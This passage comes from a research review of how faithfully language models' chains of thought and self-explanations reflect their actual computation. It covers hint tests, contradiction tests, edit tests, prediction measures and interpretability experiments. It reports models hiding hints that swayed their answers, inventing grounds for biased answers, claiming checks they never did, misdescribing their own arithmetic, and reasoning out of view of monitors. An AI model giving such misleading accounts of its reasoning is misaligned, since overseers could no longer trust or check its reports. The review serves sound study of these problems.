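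The models could answer these quizzes without writing anything down first. Anthropic points out that on harder tasks a model may have to put its real reasoning in the text. The mention rates therefore don't measure how often a chain of thought is inaccurate when the model needs it.

### What counts as mentioning a hint

Judging whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint can be hard. Suppose a model writes "the professor suggests A, but let me work it out", and then argues for A. It has mentioned the hint but presented its answer as independent of the hint.

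Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much the choice of measurement method affects faithfulness results. He collected 10,276 cases in which 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download) had switched to the answer a hint suggested, then classified them with three automatic classifiers. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second added a panel of three language models to classify texts that matched no pattern. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 and checked whether the text presented the hint as a reason for the answer.

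| Judge | All cases | Hints that appeal to someone's opinion | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 74.4% | 96.8% | 91.6% |
| Patterns and three models | 82.6% | 97.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 53.9% | 74.8% |

For the appeals to opinion, the panel method and Claude agreed on 56.5% of cases, barely more than the 53.7% expected by chance from two judges with the same pass rates. The panel method accepted 883 texts that Claude rejected, and rejected only two that Claude accepted. Switching from the panel method to Claude also moved Qwen3.5-27B from first to seventh among the 12 models, and OLMo-3.1-32B from ninth to third.

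All three figures for R1 are far above Anthropic's 39%. Young's experiment used different prompts and a different version of the model, so the gap can't be attributed to the judge alone. He recommends that researchers report the range of results from several judges, and that readers not compare rates across studies that used different judges.

The omissions are real, however. In 1,069 of the cases, or about 10%, neither the panel method nor Claude found any acknowledgment of a hint that had changed the answer.

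Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete rather than false. A model's computation runs through many parts at once, so any account of it in sentences has to omit things. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, many of the flagged chains of thought were faithful by other measures, more than half of them in some models. When the models were allowed to write more, they mentioned the hint much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that tight length limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness. This fits poorly with Anthropic's finding that chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

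When a model's written argument omits a hint that changed its answer, a reader who takes that argument as the reason for the answer is mistaken about what decided it. The omission does not prove, however, that the written steps played no part in the answer.

### Asking the question both ways round

Few real prompts contain a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same failure on ordinary factual questions. They asked a model "Is X bigger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y bigger than X?" A model that keeps answering "yes" to both, or "no" to both, probably favours that word for reasons that don't appear in its arguments.

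For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" 198 times out of 200 when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In one case, its reasoning was that a place in the Northern Hemisphere cannot be south of one in the Southern. By the same reasoning, it should have answered "yes" when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, but it answered "no" 126 times out of 200. One of these answers gave the reason that places on different continents are not meaningfully south of one another.

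The full test used 4,834 pairs of questions, mostly about obscure films, books, people and places, with ten answers to each question from each of 15 models. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions of the question.
- On all questions of the same type, such as which of two books is shorter, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5%.
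- The version it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

Models from 2024 and 2025 differed widely:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

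These rates are from the paper's 2026 version. Earlier versions gave 3.2% to 19.6%, and the rates fell as the researchers removed ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs, or nearly 100, are still ambiguous. Gemini 2.5 Pro had seven unfaithful pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had two, so ambiguity could account for all of these, but not for GPT-4o-mini's 13% rate.

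Some contradictions may arise because rewording a question changes which facts a model recalls, in which case its stated reasoning may still be faithful. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed a fact, such as a film's release date, while keeping the same kind of argument. But in a typical model, 18% of the pairs involved the same facts and a different argument, which differences in recall can't explain. Measurements of the models' internal activity also suggest that part of the bias toward one answer is present before the reasoning begins.

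The test detects only inconsistency, and a model can be consistent and still give false reasons. For example, a model might judge which of two films is newer by which is more famous, then invent release dates to match. It would answer "yes" to one version of the question and "no" to the other, and pass every time. Arcuschin and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A rate of 0.04% means that the model almost never contradicted itself across the two versions of a question.

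More reasoning did not always help. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before answering instead of 1,024, its rate rose slightly. A model that says it lacks the information has no need to rationalise an answer, and Claude said this at least once on 27.1% of the questions with the smaller budget but on only 6.5% with the larger one. In some of the cases the researchers read, the model had used the longer reasoning to make up grounds for a "yes" or "no".

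The same paper looks at correct answers to problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard undergraduate mathematics contest. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has positive whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1, tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and then stated that after "careful examination of the constraints" no other n worked. Its final answer, n = 1, was correct, but the text contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid.

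A bad proof may still be an accurate explanation, since the model may have guessed just as the text shows, but the claim to have examined the constraints is misleading. Arcuschin and colleagues compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers, and in each pair the reasoning model took fewer of these shortcuts. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier hint test in which three reasoning models were also substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though the study used only one kind of hint.

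### Cutting, editing and unlearning the reasoning

Another way to test a chain of thought is to change it and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) devised four such edits:

- Cut the text off before it reaches the answer, and ask for the answer immediately.
- Insert a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there.
- Replace the whole text with meaningless symbols, such as dots.
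- Reword the beginning without changing its meaning and let the model continue.

If the answer depends on what the text says, the first three edits should change it and the rewording should not. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, score an edit by

p − p′

where p is the model's score for its original answer before the edit, on a scale from 0 to 1, and p′ is its score afterwards. If an inserted mistake lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, the result is 0.6, which counts as strong dependence on the text.

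They also use a test that leaves the text alone and changes the model. Martin Tutek and colleagues (2025) proposed it. The experimenter adjusts the model's weights to make it "unlearn" the knowledge in one step, and then asks the question again. For a chain of thought with T steps, Sun and colleagues' version of the score is

(number of steps whose unlearning changes the answer) / T

so a five-step text in which two steps matter scores 0.4. The method is poorly suited to mathematics, because suppressing a number or an operator may damage calculations that have nothing to do with the step being tested.

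Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains of thought after every sentence to find out when the answer settles. They kept only cases where the reasoning clearly helped the model. In most of these, a single sentence took the model from no confident answer to its final one, often well before the reasoning ended. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, often settled after 13–23% of the text, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b settled after 43–68%.

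The researchers then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers up to the turning point, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. The later text often contains phrases of doubt and rechecking, so a reader might think the question was still open when the model had in effect already answered it.

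In the harshest test by Scalena and colleagues, half of the later numbers were wrong and the answer changed in 28% of runs, so their claim that these later steps have little to no influence on the answer is too strong for that test. A step can also be a genuine check without changing anything. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has checked it, even though the second sum didn't change what they paid.

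All these tests measure whether the answer depends on the text, not whether the text describes the whole process. Suppose a hint points to C, the model writes a bad argument for C, and then takes its answer from that argument. Cutting the argument would change the answer, so the text passes the edit tests. But the model wrote the argument only because of the hint, which the text doesn't mention. Zaman and Srivastava found such cases, where an unmentioned hint affected the answer through the chain of thought. They count this in favour of the text. It does show that the text affected the answer, but not that the text gives the reader the real reason for it.

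A correct explanation can also score badly on the edit tests. A model asked for 7 × 8 will probably answer 56 whether or not it writes anything first, so any explanation it writes will score near zero. Sun and colleagues point out a related limit of unlearning, which can test only knowledge stated in the text and so misses anything that influenced the text without appearing in it. Such influences seem to exist in practice, since *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that concepts that drive a model's answer internally do not always appear in its chain of thought.

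### Explanations that help to predict the model

The tests so far look for faults. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask instead how much a self-explanation is worth to someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour. Their measure is a form of simulatability:

1. A model receives a case, such as a patient's details, and gives a yes-or-no answer with an explanation.
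2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same data set, differing in at most two features.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees the original case and answer and predicts how the first model will answer the similar case.
4. The predictor makes the prediction again with the explanation in view.
5. The first model answers the similar case, which shows which predictions were right.

The result is the normalized simulatability gain:

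gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanations and 79% of the time with them. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A nine-point rise from 85% to 94% would be a gain of 0.60, because the predictor started with fewer errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations were no help, and a negative gain means they made predictions worse.

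Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas. They averaged the results over five predictors and found that every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

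Some of the remaining errors occur because models answer the same question differently on different occasions, which no explanation could predict. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would achieve a gain of 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

The paper calls between 5% and 15% of the explanations highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the similar case wrong after reading them. The rate was about 15% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that, with the numbers equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were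 swapped, it chose to swerve, although the same principle would have kept the car going straight.

The wider results don't suggest that models hide their social biases, although that example might. On the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think the main problem is that complicated criteria are hard to put into words.

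### Can an explanation predict well and still be false?

Mayne and colleagues propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This is a reasonable requirement, but an explanation that meets it can still misdescribe the model's process. One example is the lender whose past applicants had either both a home and savings or neither. If the lender's model used only home ownership but explained its decisions by savings, the explanation would still predict every decision in the records. Only an applicant with one and not the other would reveal the error, and the test would include no such applicant because Mayne and colleagues draw their comparison cases from real data. They had good reason to use real cases, since earlier researchers' artificial changes had produced medically impossible patients, but as a result the test can't separate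 features that always occur together.

In one experiment, they replaced each self-explanation with one that a model from another family had written after giving the same answer. The predictors' gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 family. Across the five families, the substitute explanations kept between 88% and 95% of the original gain. The other model had no access to the first model's computation, so most of the gain must have come from reasons that any capable model would give for that answer, not from the first model's knowledge of itself.

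The self-explanations were consistently better, though, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decision-making. The Gemma models don't write a chain of thought before answering, so their advantage can't come from rereading one. The advantage is small, but it is the part of the result most relevant to explanation accuracy.

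An explanation can also fail to help without containing any falsehood. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) tests explanations by changing the input to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Applied to a reasoning model, the method revealed new and varied cases of unfaithful reasoning without any planted hints. It also revealed cases in which the chain of thought named no wrong cause but still left the reader unable to predict what the model did. A test of prediction would count these cases as failures that a count of false statements would miss.

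### Tests that lose their signal

Mayne and colleagues object to the older tests mainly because they depend on bad behaviour. A hint test needs a model that gives in to hints, and a contradiction test needs one that gets questions wrong. As models improve, both tests produce fewer cases to examine, whether or not the explanations have become more accurate. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said the company had no workable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness.

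The contradiction test seems to be running out of cases, since the best models in Arcuschin and colleagues' study had fewer than ten unfaithful pairs. Hint tests still provide many cases. In Young's study, 12 models each answered 498 questions with five kinds of hint, and they switched to the suggested answer in about a third of the 29,880 runs. Claude models from 2026 still follow hints, although less often when the hint points to a wrong answer.

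Prediction tests don't need a model to misbehave, but they have other limits. The version by Mayne and colleagues covers only yes-or-no questions, and an average gain doesn't guarantee anything about an individual explanation. The models also had no obvious reason to conceal anything, so it is unclear whether the results would hold for a model that did. The researchers occasionally saw signs that a model had recognised that it was being tested.

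The newest models in these studies date from late 2025 and the first half of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves less text to test. Developers also often show outsiders only a summary of the chain of thought. If a hint isn't mentioned in the summary, an outside researcher can't tell whether the model mentioned it in the full chain of thought.

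### How often the measures disagree

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) applied two published measures to the same self-explanations from four older models, including GPT-4o-mini. One measure rewrites an explanation so that it supports a different answer, shows it to the model in a new session, and counts the original as faithful if the model switches to that answer. The other averages three scores, one of them from a similar rewriting test. The two measures gave opposite results for about half of the explanations.

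That figure partly reflects the researchers' choice of cutoff. The averaged measure has no natural cutoff, so they counted only the top quarter of its scores as faithful. If three-quarters of the explanations pass the rewriting test, the two measures must conflict on at least half of the explanations, even if every one in the top quarter also passes the rewriting test. If half pass, two unrelated measures would conflict on 50% of the explanations.

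The choice of measure still mattered in practice. Dhaini and colleagues used the highest-scoring explanations as worked examples in prompts for school mathematics problems. Compared with randomly chosen examples, those selected with the averaged measure lowered the accuracy of one small model, Mistral-7B, by 6 percentage points, and those selected with the rewriting measure lowered it by 41 points.

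Sun and colleagues looked for disagreement between measures by training three small models to prefer the chains of thought that scored best on a chosen measure. If the measures all gauge the same quantity, training on one should improve results on the others. Among the four edits, training on one improved the result for another in 45 of 72 comparisons on a set of science questions and 51 of 72 on a set of logic questions. Both results are above the half expected by chance, but far below what interchangeable measures would give.

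Training models to be more sensitive to inserted mistakes made them less stable under rewording in 8 of 12 comparisons. A plausible reason is that models score well on the mistake test by reacting to changes in the text, but score well on the rewording test by ignoring them. Training on the unlearning measure improved results on other tests more reliably, in 47 of 55 comparisons.

Better scores after training may not mean that the model reasons differently. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a model was asked how to improve one's health and given the fact that rest is good for health. Before training, it chose "a spa trip" but wrote that a spa's benefits might not amount to a general improvement in health. After training, it chose the same answer and wrote that a spa trip implies rest. The new text supports the answer better, but the text alone doesn't show whether training changed how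 the model chose the answer or only how it explained the choice.

Researchers can check a measure of faithfulness by applying it to two models, one of which they already have reason to think is more faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) did this with several new measures, using how often each model stated its reasons as the outside standard. Every measure showed a statistically significant difference, but one, which blocks part of the model's attention to estimate how much the answer depends on the reasoning, ranked the models in the wrong order. The outside standard is uncertain too, since Young found that the ranking of models on a similar standard depends on the judge. Sun and colleagues accordingly treat all six of their measures as proxies for faithfulness, and say that no definitive measure exists while the model's real reasoning is unknown.

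## Comparing self-explanations with a model's internal computation

Researchers can sometimes check a self-explanation more directly by examining the computation that produced the answer. They cannot yet trace all of a large model's reasoning this way, but in experiments since 2025 they have recovered parts of it and compared them with the model's own explanation.

### How researchers look inside a model

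A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but its activations, the numbers it calculates from a prompt, differ from one prompt to the next. For every word or part of a word, each layer produces a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long, which researchers call a vector.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one fact from these lists. They might record a model's activations for a thousand sentences, half in French and half in German, and train the probe to tell the two apart. If it also succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about the language, although the model may not use it.

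Researchers can test whether a model uses a particular intermediate step by changing some of its activations partway through the computation, letting it finish, and comparing the output with the original. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model therefore worked out the state first and used it to find the capital.

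### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers used the same tools to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two paths running in parallel:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. It treated the problem as a number near 36 plus a number near 60 and arrived at a sum near 92.
- The other path found only the last digit. It had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

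The model then combined the two results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Part of this is close to the truth, because one path did combine the 6 and the 9. But the researchers found no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens, and Claude didn't mention the estimate.

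Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but separately developed its own way of doing arithmetic internally. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned of this gap between explanation and computation in 2020, before anyone could observe it in such detail.

An intervention supports the finding about the last digit. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also helps the model predict the year of a journal volume in a citation. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the final digit.

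Some self-explanations pass the same check. Claude wrote that it had computed the square root of 0.64 using the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step inside the model. But Claude also claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, and they found no sign of that calculation.

The missing calculation is weaker evidence than the paths the researchers did find, because their method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts and can miss steps. Understanding the trace for a prompt of a few dozen words also took a few hours of human effort, so the method is impractical for routinely checking explanations.

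### Asking models about preferences that training gave them

Instead of working out what a model does, researchers can train it to do something they have chosen and then ask about it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two products of one kind. Macbeth, for example, buys condos, and Thor buys refrigerators. Every product has five attributes, and each character gives each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. The character then picks the option with the higher score:

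score = Σ ωᵢ × oᵢ

where ωᵢ is the weight of attribute i and oᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, put on a common scale.

Suppose only two attributes matter, and Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of +80 and floor area a weight of −50. A condo with values of 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.8 for floor area scores 72 − 40 = 32. A condo with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 40 − 5 = 35, so Macbeth chooses the smaller one. Someone relying on common sense would not predict this choice, which is why the researchers made the weights random.

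Plunkett and colleagues gave the models 50 choices by each character but never the weights behind them. They then presented new pairs of products and used the models' choices to calculate the weights they were applying. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, where the earlier choices were not available, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the ones in use at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which lacked the new preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the accuracy did not come from guessing what people usually like.

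The researchers then trained the models further on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also improved reports about preferences that the models already had. A correlation of 0.75 means that the reports account for only a little over half of the variation in the weights.

The reports are partly accurate, but they may not come from inspecting the choice as the model makes it. Training on Macbeth's choices could also have stored a general fact in the model, such as "Macbeth likes high ceilings". The model could then recall this fact when asked, much as a person can say "I prefer tea" without observing how they decide what to order. Plunkett and colleagues do not rule this out.

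The difference matters if the stored description and the process behind the choices can come apart. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, show that they can. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, and tested the largest one, with 32 billion weights, at several points in its training:

| Training step | Choices match the intended weights | Reports match the weights in use |
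|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | about 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 training steps, the model mostly made the choices the researchers intended but could explain little about why. Its reports became accurate later, although it was never trained to report anything. In a comparison of models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, every model learned to choose well, but only the largest began to describe its new preferences.

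The location of the preferences within the model seems to explain some of this. A model runs its layers in order, so the part that puts a preference into words can use only what earlier layers have supplied. Atkinson and colleagues removed the training layer by layer and found that the model that reported well depended on layers five or six places earlier than the model that reported badly. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model that normally reported badly, its reports became markedly more accurate.

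They then trained 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, with one good and one bad reporter in each pair, and estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns of contributions was 0.34 in the good reporters and 0.08 in the bad ones, where 1 would mean identical. The good reporters seem to use some of the same information for both tasks, which is evidence against a separate stored description. But that information is itself a stored preference, so a model could report it correctly without monitoring any particular decision.

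### Inserting a concept and asking the model about it

To test whether a model can report a temporary internal state, researchers need to create one that it could not have learned about in training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, set four conditions for such a report:

1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have produced a different report.
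3. The dependence is internal. A model that notices it keeps mentioning the sea, and concludes that it has the sea on its mind, is reading its own output.
4. The model registers the state as a state before describing it. If someone stimulates a model to say "love", it may answer "I am thinking about love" simply because "love" was the next word to come out.

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded a Claude model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector that roughly represents dust. He told the model that researchers might insert thoughts into its activations, added the vector while it was replying, and asked whether it detected anything. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an inserted thought before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept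 correctly.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then Anthropic's most capable models, succeeded about 20% of the time at the layer and strength that worked best. They gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. With so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is well below 20%.

In one failure, Lindsey inserted the concept of the ocean, and Claude replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In other failures, stronger insertions made the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. When Lindsey left out the explanation about inserted thoughts and simply asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the insertion.

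He checked whether the inserted vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes. Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no. Only the model's detection of the inserted concept and its naming of that concept have any support. Claude often added that the thought felt "overly intense" or artificial, but the experiment did not test those claims.

In another experiment, Lindsey wrote "bread" as Claude's reply to a prompt where it made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. If he had also inserted the concept of bread into Claude's activations before that reply, Claude tended to say it had intended the word. Claude's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text, but the answer it gave when the concept was inserted was false.

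### Challenges to the insertion experiments

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that noticing an inserted concept requires access to internal states, because the text of the prompt does not change, but they argue that this is not introspection in a strong sense. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something about my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. A simple alarm that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could therefore get every trial right with no other representation of its own state.

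To separate the two possibilities, they added "gaslight" trials, in which they inserted nothing and instead used an unusual prompt to push the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often mistook these trials for insertions, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart. A model that makes this mistake correctly detects something odd, but its explanation is inaccurate because it attributes the prompt's effect to tampering.

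Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Claude because outsiders cannot access its activations. Their result shows that the original design cannot distinguish an alarm from self-monitoring, and that four other models fail a test that does distinguish them. It is unknown whether Opus 4.1 would also fail.

They also re-examined experiments in which a model predicts labels that researchers have calculated from its activations. In one, Llama-3.1-8B predicted these labels for short descriptions of behaviour, such as telling a baby "I loved her". It did well, but so did a classifier given only the words of the descriptions. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label. A model can therefore appear to introspect when it is only using the text of the prompt.

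In a broader test, models showed no ability to report changes to their computation. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports more than 78,000 measurements on eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. Ferrara altered part of the computation while a model worked on an ordinary benchmark question, then asked whether anything had changed. Matched sham runs used the same question without altering the computation.

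The main measure is the share of pairs in which the altered run receives a higher detection score than the sham run, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs, and a statistical test indicated that any real advantage over guessing was below 0.15 percentage points.

The models' internal activations contained the information needed to report the change. In the two models for which Ferrara had carefully calibrated the strength of the change, probes distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. At the last layer before the answer, a probe made no errors on the test cases. Ferrara also tested a model that had been trained to report such changes, and it classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly. The test could therefore detect success, so a lack of sensitivity doesn't explain the null result.

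But a probe has an advantage over the model it reads, because researchers train it on many labelled examples, while the model has to interpret an unfamiliar question about itself with no practice. One of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer in every usable trial, so its score was exactly 0.5, whether or not it had detected the alterations. However, its stated confidence was lower after real alterations, which separated altered runs from sham runs with a score of 0.647. Some of the signal therefore reached its stated confidence, but not the yes-or-no answer that a person would rely on.

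### Why the results differ so much

One difference is model size. Ferrara's largest model had 15 billion weights, and Atkinson and colleagues saw accurate reports of new preferences only in much larger models. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because other small models do well on a different task.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave three open-weight models a prompt with ten labelled words. They inserted a concept at one position, or nowhere, and the model had to give the position or answer "none". Ely Hahami and colleagues had found a flaw in yes-or-no questions, where insertions can push models towards "yes". The ten-position test avoids this flaw because a general tendency to say yes doesn't help a model choose between positions. Zou and colleagues also read the answer from the model's first output, before it had written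 any text that might give it a clue.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used a similar task with nine sentences and OLMo 3, a model with 32 billion weights whose developers have published every stage of its training. The four sets of results look very different side by side:

| Models | Task | Success | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | notice and name an inserted concept | about 20% | no false alarms in 100 trials |
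| Eight open models, up to 15 billion weights | say whether anything changed | same as guessing | probes: 75% and 95.8% in two models |
| Three open models, 4 to 12 billion weights | pick the altered position out of ten | 44% to 66% | guessing: 10% |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion weights | pick the altered sentence out of nine | 38% or 90% | guessing: 11% |

The same OLMo model was 89.6% accurate when Rubin and colleagues made the change at the first layer, and 37.7% accurate when they made an equally strong change six layers later. They chose the first-layer setting because it gave the best results in a search. Zou and colleagues likewise tuned the layer and strength, and kept the 300 concepts that their models located best. High scores in these experiments show what a model can do under favourable conditions, but not how often it would notice an internal change in ordinary use. A failure under one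 set of conditions also does not prove that a model is generally unable to notice such changes.

False alarms also depend on irrelevant details. When nothing had been inserted, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" in 70% of trials if the positions were labeled 0 to 9 in order, but in only 13% if the digits were shuffled. A user who asked this model whether its processing had been disturbed could get a different answer depending on how the question was laid out.

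Locating a change may also be an easy task. In Rubin and colleagues' experiments, a probe identified the altered sentence with 37% accuracy when OLMo's weights were still random, compared with 11% when the labels were shuffled. The network's design is enough to carry some information about the change forward, even without training. Early in training, the probe reached 98.3% accuracy while the model was still guessing, and the model learned to use the information only later. A model's success at reporting such an obvious change is little reason to expect it to report accurately how it reached an ordinary answer.

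### How a change becomes a report

Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. A report meets Lindsey's conditions if it depends on the internal change, is not inferred from the model's own text, and is more than a direct translation of the change into words. The disagreement is partly about what to call the ability. Studies of mechanism can at least show whether there is an intermediate step inside the model between the change and the report.

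Zou and colleagues looked for this in the attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. They found two groups, which they call gate heads and router heads. Gate heads affect whether the model reports any change, and router heads affect which position it names. In each model they selected 32 gate heads, about 3% to 4% of the total, and found only one or two router heads in a later layer.

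They tested the division by copying activations between runs. When they gave the gate heads activations from an undisturbed run, the model tended to answer "none", even when the router heads still had the correct position. When they gave the gate heads activations from a run with an insertion at one position, and the router heads activations from a run with an insertion at another, the model usually named the second position. Redirecting the router heads' attention to a different word often changed the answer to match.

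Inserting random vectors of the same size left the models' accuracy below chance, which is evidence that the models were not responding only to the size of a disturbance. Putting the word for the concept in the text, without inserting a vector, did not produce the effect either. Uzay Macar and colleagues (2026) had earlier described a similar mechanism, in which signs of a disturbance suppress a default answer of "no".

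These results make it unlikely that every correct report is a lucky guess or an echo of the prompt. They do not settle the objection about gaslight trials, because a two-part mechanism could still respond the same way to an inserted concept and a strange prompt. They also concern only disturbances that researchers created. Claude misdescribed how it added 36 and 59 when nobody had disturbed the computation, so a good tampering detector would not have corrected the error.

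### Tools that translate activations into text

If a model's explanation of its own computation is unreliable, researchers can train a separate tool to describe the model's activations. The tool's description can also be clear but false.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a tool from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recreate the vector. Training minimises the average squared error:

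L = E [ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

where h is the original vector, z the description and AR(z) the reconstruction. The researchers report success as the share of variation explained:

1 − L / E [ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

where h̄ is the average vector. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect copy. Their tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula does not require the description to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained them on summaries of text written by another Claude model, and penalised large departures from normal writing.

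The descriptions have led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the user's first language being Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

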